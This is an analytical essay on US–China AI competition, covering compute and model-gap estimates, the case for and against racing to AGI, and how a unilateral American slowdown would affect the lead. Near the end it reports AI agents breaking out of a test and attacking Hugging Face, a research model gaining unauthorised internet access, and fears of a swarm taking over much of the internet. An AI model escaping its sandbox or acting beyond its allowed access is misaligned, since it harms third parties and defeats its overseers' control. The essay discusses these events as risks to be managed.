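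The "missile gap" followed. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, US intelligence thought the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The estimates for 1961 fell as that year approached and satellite photographs came in.

| Date of the US estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
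| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Actual number | about 4 |

The United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles. Early forecasts of the Soviet force were so wrong largely because they described what Soviet factories could produce if Moscow ordered a crash program. Moscow had not ordered one, partly because its first missile was huge and slow to fuel. The analysts had followed the rule of planning for what a rival can do, but they had treated weapons the Soviet Union could build as weapons it would soon have.

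Washington still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Nikita Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba partly to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range ones, and the Soviet Union later built more intercontinental missiles than the United States had. Historians disagree about how much of this the American buildup caused. Analysts also sometimes underestimate a rival. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers had been mostly too low for much of the 1960s.

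### How governments judge intentions in practice

Leaders consider an adversary's intentions even when the rule is to plan for its capabilities. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Columbia University, studied British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), she found that leaders judge intentions by what they already believe and by vivid personal impressions, especially from meetings. Intelligence services rely heavily on the adversary's military inventory, which they are good at counting.

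Both habits can go wrong. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and came away thinking he could rely on Hitler's word. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over several summits and was closer to the truth than the officials who kept counting warheads. A president who has met Xi Jinping will probably form a view of what Xi wants from AI, and that view may outweigh the evidence in translated planning documents. The intelligence agencies, if they behave as Yarhi-Milo found, will count chips and data centers and pay less attention to research ideas because they can't photograph them.

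### What China can do now

China has much less compute than the United States, although the size of the gap depends on how one counts. The research group Epoch AI uses customs records and production data to estimate where chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. Counting by owner, Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025.

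The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may be a third of China's total. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese firms also rent American chips in data centers abroad, and neither share includes those. Chinese figures are generally less reliable than American ones. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on verified Chinese systems as a lower bound because the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

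Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is far behind Nvidia in both quality and quantity. Its Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Measured by peak arithmetic speed, each Huawei chip is about a seventh as powerful as an Nvidia chip, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total. Huawei probably does worse in practice because its software is less mature. The Institute for Progress puts Huawei even lower, at 1% to 2% of American output, in an estimate that David Feith of the Hudson Institute gave the Senate in June (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*).

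The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Huawei has relied partly on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, and Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and in 2024 alone it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity. By comparison, the computers at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, need 0.17 gigawatts. Cheap power lets Chinese firms make up for weak chips by linking more of them together, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. Huawei's largest linked system joins 384 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72.

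The two countries are closer to even in talent. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth of researchers, 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, up from 11% in China three years earlier. Nearly half had earned their first degree in China. Those figures are old, and they leave out engineers who do not publish. The number of strong teams also matters, because a government that wanted to race could choose among them. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens of Chinese labs.

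### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

The gap between models looks much smaller than the gap in compute, but measures of it disagree badly. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at about 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. The article also gave Stanford's figure for March, 2.7%.

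Stanford's 2.7% figure shows why percentages can mislead. It comes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The Next Web (2026) reported scores of 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464, but the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing anything about the models. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is some evidence of how the models compare on everyday questions, but it reveals very little about AGI research.

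The gap between Chinese and American models is wider on harder tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June. On a public test of graduate-level science, the model scored 91%, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 42%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. Good models have little room left to improve on the science test, and developers can prepare for public tests in ways they cannot for private ones.

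CAISI combines its test results into a single scale to find which American model a Chinese model matches. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In April, CAISI had put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and was never less than four months or more than 14. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the gap was two to three months.

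Estimates of China's lag differ partly because they use different methods. Labs release models in jumps, so a Chinese model's capability usually falls between those of two American ones. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing it with either one will overstate or understate the lag, and that a smooth line through the data is probably better. Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). An American lead of about half a year in released models, give or take a few months, is a reasonable working figure.

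Some of China's AI capability comes from American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) described a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs in training. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that American companies' better safeguards against such distillation had helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas compute.

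tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate homegrown capabilities from those derived from the United States, such as smuggled chips and distillation. They think planners should ask what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. This is a real difficulty for the old rule, which treats capability as a fact about the rival. Soviet missile production did not depend on access to American missiles.

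### Why chips say so little about goals

A count of AI chips reveals much less about what their owner is preparing for than a count of missiles does, because missiles have one main use and chips have many. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia for inference, which means running finished models for users (Channel Insider, *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*, 2026). Those chips could support wider adoption of AI, but they could also support AI research, which now involves running models constantly to generate training data and to let agents carry out experiments. Epoch AI points out that even in the United States, much AI compute is used for something other than the leading labs' work. A large total is therefore compatible with a race to AGI, a cloud business, or high demand for video apps.

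The gap between US and Chinese models doesn't show what China intends either. One would expect a six-month lag from a fast follower, a country racing to AGI with too few chips, or private firms that just want customers.

In Singer's formula, better data on Chinese capability does not help estimate Chinese intent. American planners can avoid this problem by assuming the worst about China's intent, but Beijing may assume the worst about America's. Chinese planners who looked only at capability would see a rival with seven times their country's compute and a far better supply of chips. By the reasoning American hawks urge on Washington, they should already have started racing. They apparently have not, which is some evidence that governments do not plan strictly by capability, or that Beijing does not think AGI is close enough to matter.

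When applied to China's current capabilities, the rule also gives less cause for alarm than its proponents tend to suggest. A country with less than 4% of Nvidia's output seems unlikely to overtake the United States by brute force. The more alarming conclusion relies on what China could build, which is the same mistake that led to the missile gap.

### Capability plus the time to convert it

One compromise is for the United States to plan for the capabilities China could acquire before the United States could respond. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took a similar approach. It aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to act whatever Iran decided.

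Let C be the time that Beijing would need, after deciding to race, to turn what it has into the capability that Washington fears. Let D be the time before Washington noticed, and R the time that an American response would take. Washington can afford to wait for the decision if

C > D + R

For new data centers, C is long. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023. The first AI building started up in June 2025, and the site reached 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, nearly three years after the start. The site has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Buildings at Horinger take about two years on average from the first shell to full operation. Outsiders can follow much of this work by satellite. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates each stage from satellite images, using signs such as spinning cooling-tower fans and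 parked cars. If C is 24 months, D is six and R is 12, the United States has six months to spare.

Beijing could move faster by pooling the chips China already has, which might take months and would be harder to see, but the gain would be limited. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute, the total at the end of 2025 was about 2 million. Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million, judging by the comparison with Horinger. So even with every AI chip in the country, Beijing would have had less than twice the compute of one American site. Chinese chips also often run on different software, so they would not work well as a single machine. Such an effort could perhaps rival one American lab, which would be serious. But American labs could respond with chips they already have, so R would be short too.

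The compromise works worst if China needs little compute to catch up. A Chinese team might discover a way to train powerful models with far less compute, which satellites would not detect. Or China might steal the weights of an American AGI. Running a finished model takes far less compute than developing it, and Horinger alone could probably run many copies. C would then be a matter of weeks, D might be longer than C, and securing American labs against a determined state would probably take years. In that case, it would be a mistake to wait for evidence that China had decided to race.

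Washington should therefore follow the old rule selectively. It should protect model weights and prepare for Chinese cyberattacks on the assumption that China will do what it can. That assumption does not require a crash program for AGI, because China's shortage of chips gives the United States time to respond to most of the ways China could catch up. Someone who expects a cheap breakthrough to make chips unimportant should be less comfortable forgoing a crash program, though one built around chips would not help much in that case either. Feith and other supporters of export controls would lengthen C by keeping China short of compute.

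The method also depends on keeping R short. In 1919 the British government told its armed forces to assume that there would be no great war for ten years, which was a fair estimate of how long a new enemy would need to prepare. But in 1928 the government decided that the ten years would restart every day, so they never ran out, and arms factories and shipyards closed for lack of orders. By the time it dropped the rule in 1932, seven years before the Second World War, Britain had lost much of its ability to rearm quickly.

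## Is there still a reason to race toward AGI?

The case for an American race to AGI has four steps:

1. The first country to build AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. If the United States slows down, China will get there first.
3. A Chinese victory would be worse than the dangers of hurrying.
4. Therefore, the United States must not slow down.

The best-known official call for a race came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its top recommendation. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.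 The commission's definition of AGI included surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, so it was asking for something close to superintelligence. By 2025, its top recommendation had changed to a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the most dramatic case for a decisive advantage. In *Situational Awareness*, he expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and thinks the leader's economy could grow by tens of percent a year. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants a big lead for a different reason. In *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, 2025), he argues that China is unlikely to cooperate and has a poor safety culture, so near-equality between the two countries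 would start a race to the bottom on safety and ethics. He considers the race "already underway".

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the argument for racing in order to attack it. They add the premise that AGI is feasible soon, and note that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all publicly said they expect it soon. They conclude that the argument would require a country to avoid any rule that might slow its own labs and to try to slow its rival's.

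### What survives if China is not racing

The argument for racing toward AGI fails at its claim that China is pursuing AGI. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). Jacob Stokes is a little less sure. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), he finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but that it does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so.

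If China is not racing to build AGI, a modest American slowdown would not let China build it first. A permanent halt still might, because China could eventually overtake the United States without hurrying. A Chinese victory may still be worse than the risks of haste, but that is a weaker reason to race if such a victory is unlikely.

AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, which is a reason to hurry whether or not China is pursuing it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that it is better to have such benefits sooner, all else being equal. As a rough calculation, suppose AGI would bring equal benefits every year for a century, unless a disaster destroyed them all. Delaying it by a year would lose about 1% of the total, so the delay would be worthwhile if the extra care cut the chance of disaster by more than about one percentage point. Someone who cares mainly about people who are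 ill today would want a larger reduction in risk to justify the delay.

Rivalry between American firms explains why they hurry, but it does not give the US government a reason to want them to. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its competitors. The government could require all American labs to slow down together, so that none would fall behind the others.

Competition from countries other than China is a weak reason to race toward AGI for now. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But a research program is far from being a frontier lab. By Epoch AI's estimates, all countries other than the United States and China together account for less than a fifth of recently added AI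 compute, and many of those countries are American allies.

The possibility that China is a fast follower is harder to dismiss. If Chinese labs copy each American advance six months later, faster American progress leaves the lead at six months but widens the gap in capability, because American labs get further in that time. Better security would be a safer way to widen the gap, since it would lengthen China's delay without making anyone move faster.

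### Would AGI bring a decisive advantage?

The claim that AGI would let its owner dominate other countries could be false even if China is racing to build it, so it needs to be tested separately. In a CNAS report, Stokes rejects the idea that AGI would bring dominance automatically. A country with AGI would gain wealth or power only after applying it to particular tasks and doing them more cheaply than by other means. He describes five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects.

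Losing control of AGI would hardly strengthen the country that built it, and AGI's political effects could also weaken that country. Alvin Graylin has spent 35 years working on technology businesses in China and writes for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. His paper *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites World Bank data that put the share of workers exposed to AI at over 60% in the United States and about 40% in China. If AGI caused mass unemployment, the US government might have little attention left for trying to dominate other countries.

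The other mechanisms could add power, but they have limits. AI may be very persuasive, but Beijing controls what people in China can read. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say some researchers think military strength depends mainly on having many key weapons, such as drones. AGI could quickly design better drones, but factories would still have to build them. Specialists disagree about whether AI could find a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect them even against superintelligence.

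Stokes also advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first. This advice makes sense only if the country that comes second can recover.

Economic growth is the mechanism with the most detailed model. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulates a leader and a follower and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, adoption and hardware. In the model, better AI encourages wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and then the simulation runs for 20 years.

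Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. In about 21% of them, the gap between leader and follower tended to close. In about 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, and 96% of those extreme cases involved AI progress that fed on itself, as in an intelligence explosion. Most of the remaining 4% involved a slower loop in which income went into hardware that brought in more income.

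The length of the head start mattered less than one might expect. When investment adjusted quickly, a three-month head start led to a hundredfold gap in 46% of the simulations, and a 24-month head start did so in 62%. This gives some support to racing, since even a short lead was often enough to produce the gap. But the percentages are not forecasts. Nobody knows the true values of the assumptions, so Sytsma drew them evenly from wide ranges. He also assumed that AGI could replace human workers perfectly and that nobody would lose control of it. Even under these assumptions, the extreme cases with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap.

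Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If domination requires a 15-level gap and the United States is six months ahead, its labs would have to advance a level about every 12 days to achieve it, which is hard to imagine without an intelligence explosion.

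An intelligence explosion would also make AI harder to control, since people would have very little time to check each new system. A country that loses control of its AI does not have a decisive advantage, however capable the AI is. The two main claims of the racing argument are therefore in tension, because the conditions that would make a lead most decisive would also make rushing most dangerous. This is probably the best argument against racing in the literature, and it holds even if China is racing.

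A rival could also steal the leader's technology before the leader's advantage became decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' security is generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale, and only level five would stop the most determined state attackers. If theft failed, a rival that expected to lose its independence might sabotage data centers or even bomb them.

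Graylin goes further and says there is no finish line. He notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. He also points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Mythos, but since both companies are American, this shows little about China's ability to catch up. His evidence comes from a period of fairly steady progress, and people who expect an intelligence explosion think that period will end. They may be right, so a decisive advantage remains possible, but it is much less certain than the racing argument assumes.

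### What racing adds to the danger

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race: losing it, starting a war and losing control of AI. If China is not racing, the United States would largely create the first danger itself by starting a race.

A war could begin in several ways. AI is hard to count, so two governments could each believe they were stronger. If one expected the other to gain a decisive advantage soon, it might attack while it still could. Rendall and colleagues compare this situation with the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was willing to risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining ground. They admit that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make such an attack less likely. Much of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where the United States and China might fight anyway.

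Supporters of racing have a serious reply to concerns about loss of control. Slowing AI down could slow safety research too, because researchers need powerful models to study and may soon need them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. Also, much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities, which are of little use if nobody is willing to stop development when a model fails them.

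They add that technical safety work would not remove the other catastrophic risks they list. A government could misuse an AI that obeyed it perfectly. Rapid disruption could wear institutions down until they collapsed, and people could gradually hand over power to AI because their competitors were doing so. Much of this requires laws, treaties and public debate, which are slow.

The payoffs Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use show what their case depends on. The table gives each outcome's value to the United States. In the bottom row, the first number is the value that supporters of racing assign, and the second is Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised value.

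| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

With the original numbers, racing is better for the United States whatever China does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of winning alone because they doubt that AGI would bring a decisive advantage, and they lower the value of a two-sided race because of its dangers. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true if a dominant strategy has to be better in every case, but in the revised table racing is still better if China races and no worse if it doesn't. On these numbers, racing is still the better choice if there is even a small chance that China will race, as long as the American choice doesn't affect China's.

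Their case therefore also depends on American racing making China more likely to race. Suppose, as before, that the chance of a Chinese race is 15% if the United States holds back and 40% if it races. Holding back is then worth 0.85 × 3 = 2.55, and racing is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. If American racing raised the chance only to 20%, racing would be worth 2.6, slightly more than holding back. The authors warn that only the order of their numbers means much, so the calculation cannot settle the question, though it helps identify what matters. They also leave out the possibility that human extinction is much worse than Chinese dominance. If a two-sided race were worth less than zero, holding back would never be the worse choice.

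They take no position on what to do if China were certain to race no matter what, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. If China did start racing, they would look first to agreements and perhaps to deterrence, in which each side threatens to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. But they concede that deterrence could escalate into war and would not stop progress in algorithms.

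Aschenbrenner answers the safety objection by arguing that the United States should build a large lead so that it can slow down to work on safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington would slow down when the time came. They doubt the current administration would, and they note that a monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United States. The plan also makes less sense if China is not racing, because the United States could be careful now without building a bigger lead.

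Some specialists, including Sarah Kreps in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, think that faster development could make the world more stable. The paper contains conflicting views on whether the greater danger is the race itself or the ambiguous period before AGI, when nobody knows who is ahead. If it is the ambiguous period, there is some reason to get through it quickly. But speed helps only if the world after AGI is more stable than the world before it, and hurrying would leave less time for the agreements and safeguards that might make it so.

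### China as an argument against safety rules

The racing argument affects American policy even though Congress has not created a Manhattan Project for AI. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, when neither Congress nor the White House planned much regulation of AI. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, connects the two in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), calling the result the "Regulation Sacrifice" and summarizing it as "win first, tidy up later."

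Abiri gives many examples of people citing competition with China to oppose restrictions on technology companies. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to beat China, though the ban did not become law. OpenAI told the White House that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, though he has since called for a slowdown. The argument is older than the AGI race. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Because companies have used the argument against both antitrust and AI safety rules, it probably reflects their interests more than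 evidence about China.

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether deregulation would help the US win it. Deregulation would help only if speed brought a lasting lead, rules slowed firms down a lot, and the extra speed made the country safer overall. He argues against all three assumptions, with mixed success. As evidence that leads do not last, he notes that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Those percentages come from user ratings of chatbots and have the same weakness as Stanford's 2.7% figure. His case that good rules can help innovation relies a good deal on studies of environmental regulation, and safety tests for AI may work differently.

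He is more convincing on security. Requiring companies to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon protects Americans from terrorists as well as states. If Chinese labs copy a dangerous American model, it may also be dangerous in Chinese hands six months later.

How much a rule shrinks the US lead depends on whether it delays releases or research. Suppose the United States requires 30 days of testing before each release, while developers keep working on the next model. Each model comes out 30 days late, but the delays do not add up, so a six-month lead in released models becomes a five-month lead and stays there. A rule that slowed research by 10% would shrink the lead further every year. Critics who object to testing requirements often have rules that slow research in mind.

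The claim that China will not slow down is also weak. Graylin notes that China's AI industry is one of the most heavily regulated in the world, and that Beijing requires companies to get approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. This only partly rebuts the claim, because many Chinese rules protect the Party from unwelcome content and do little to prevent loss of control over AI. Beijing has also loosened its rules to help its companies. In 2023 it dropped a plan to license all generative AI services before release, although it kept security assessments and content rules. Each government can therefore use the other's leniency to justify its own.

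If China is not racing to AGI, the national security case against rules for frontier research is much weaker. Rules that made it harder for hospitals or factories to use AI could still hold the United States back in the competition to put AI to use, which China has definitely entered. But a safety test for the most powerful new models would put almost no burden on a factory that used an older one.

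### Where speed helps and where it is dangerous

Whether the United States should race depends on the field, because China competes much harder in some fields than in others, and the danger of haste varies just as much.

| Field | How hard China competes | What haste adds to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI that automates AI research | Growing interest, but modest results and far less compute | A lot: people may lose the ability to check or stop what they build |
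| Robotics | Very hard | Little beyond ordinary accidents |
| Cheap open-weight models | Very hard | Some: nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded |
| Military uses | Hard | Little in logistics, a lot in decisions about nuclear weapons |

The case for holding back is clearest for AI that automates AI research, because this is the work most likely to cause an intelligence explosion and American labs are mainly racing one another to do it. Chinese labs are interested too, but they have much less compute for the experiments it requires, and what they have shown so far is closer to automated engineering. The case for American restraint would weaken if they gained much more compute or came far closer to automating research, so US intelligence agencies should watch this field more closely than any other.

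Robotics is close to the opposite case. Graylin reports that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from USCC, which had earlier called for a race to AGI, warns that China's factories generate data that improve its industrial AI, and that this improvement depends less and less on having the best chips. An American crash program for AGI would do little to counter this advantage in the short run. AGI could eventually design and run better factories than China's, as the program's supporters would argue, but by then China might have ten more years of data and millions more robots.

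Graylin puts the price of leading Chinese models at about a tenth of their American rivals'. American firms could compete on price by releasing smaller, cheaper models that are well behind the frontier. These still need safety testing, but developers understand them much better than they do new frontier models.

Graylin writes that it can take more than 12 months for the US military to approve a model for classified work. He cites reports that American planners used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, for operations against Iran. If those reports are right, faster approval could give the armed forces an extra year of progress without any lab training a more powerful model. Faster approval would be useful in maintenance, supply and much of planning, but reckless in nuclear command, where the main danger is that leaders will have too little time to think.

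## How far could the United States slow down on its own?

In 2026, several American AI companies slowed parts of their own work, and some of their executives and staff asked for rules or tools that could slow everyone. Much of this required no agreement with China. How far the United States can safely slow down on its own depends mainly on how large its lead is and how much of China's progress comes from copying American work.

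### What people proposed and did in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on July 28, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, because those tools do not exist yet. It did not ask for a pause. Eventually, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed it. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026).

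The signers do not name China, but they write that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This claim is about pressure, not goals, so it could be true even if China only wanted to sell AI. One signer went further than the statement, adding that pacing "works only if it is done internationally".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for an actual slowdown in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

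1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Neither of the first two steps requires China's cooperation. Amodei assumes that the American lead is large enough to survive them, and he wants to keep export controls in place while the two countries talk.

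In November, Anthropic's CEO proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its newest part would limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build later models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version of this itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

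Amodei still opposes a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This assumes that China would keep developing AI if the United States stopped, though not that China is racing now. It is a good reason not to stop permanently but a weaker one not to stop for three months, and Amodei doesn't separate the two. His opposition doesn't rest on China alone, since he also thinks that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely.

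OpenAI has twice paused parts of its work. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. The company cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, an episode covered in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The August announcement does not mention China. Presumably OpenAI thought that a few weeks' delay would make no difference to competition with China, or that the pause was necessary whatever China did.

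The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to slow down much more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing. This plan depends more than the others on China's goals being open to influence.

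### How a fast follower keeps up

A follower's one large advantage over a leader is knowing what works. A published paper may describe a method in enough detail to reproduce it. Even a product launch without technical details shows that a goal is reachable and spares the follower some failed experiments.

Open-weight models help a follower more, because the follower can study them and train them for new purposes. This help probably matters less to China than it once did, since most leading Chinese labs now release strong open-weight models of their own.

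A developer that is behind can distill a rival's stronger model without access to its weights, as long as the rival lets customers use the model. The developer can pick up some of the model's skills without repeating all the research behind them, but only skills that customers can see in use. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that in July Anthropic thought Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap this way.

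Theft is the only one of these routes that reaches unreleased models. A thief who takes a model's weights has the whole model, but one who takes research secrets still needs chips to train one.

Smuggled chips and rented foreign data centers also help Chinese labs stay close, as The Decoder noted in its account of an Anthropic policy paper. Unlike copying, though, they let a lab do more research of its own, and an American pause would not slow that research down.

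A US pause would slow Chinese companies' copying of American AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies held back, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms and models to steal.

### What a pause does to the lead

Suppose the United States is six months ahead and pauses for three. If Chinese labs make all their progress independently, they gain three months, and the lead falls to three. If half of their progress depends on copying new American advances, they gain only a month and a half, and the lead falls to 4.5 months. As a formula:

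lead after the pause = lead before − length of pause × (1 − share copied)

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on copying | Lead after a three-month pause | Lead after a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 0 |
| Half | 4.5 months | 3 months |
| All | 6 months | 6 months |

This estimate is slightly too favorable to the pause because it assumes that copying slows on the first day. A follower six months behind still has up to six months of earlier American work to copy. Suppose each American advance takes six months to reach Chinese labs. China would then continue at full speed for the first six months, including all three months of the pause, and the lead would drop to three months. Chinese labs would reach the gap in American work in months seven to nine and slow to half speed. American labs would be moving again by then, so the lead would climb back to 4.5 months. Planners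 therefore have to be able to accept a temporary drop to three months.

Nobody has measured how much of China's AI progress depends on copying US models. Anthropic's complaints about copying imply that the share is large, and the company uses them to argue for tighter controls. But if the share is large, the US would also lose less ground to China by slowing down, which Amodei doesn't take into account in his argument against pausing. Chan's view that distillation only partly explains Chinese progress points to a smaller share, in which case the US would lose more ground by pausing.

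The share depends on why China is not racing. If Beijing plans to let American firms go first and then copy them, the share is high and the United States can wait. If Chinese labs are short of chips but inventive, the share is lower. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) objects to slowing down at all. But in this example the United States would give up between a month and a half and three months of lead, and a China that is not racing might make little use of that time at the frontier.

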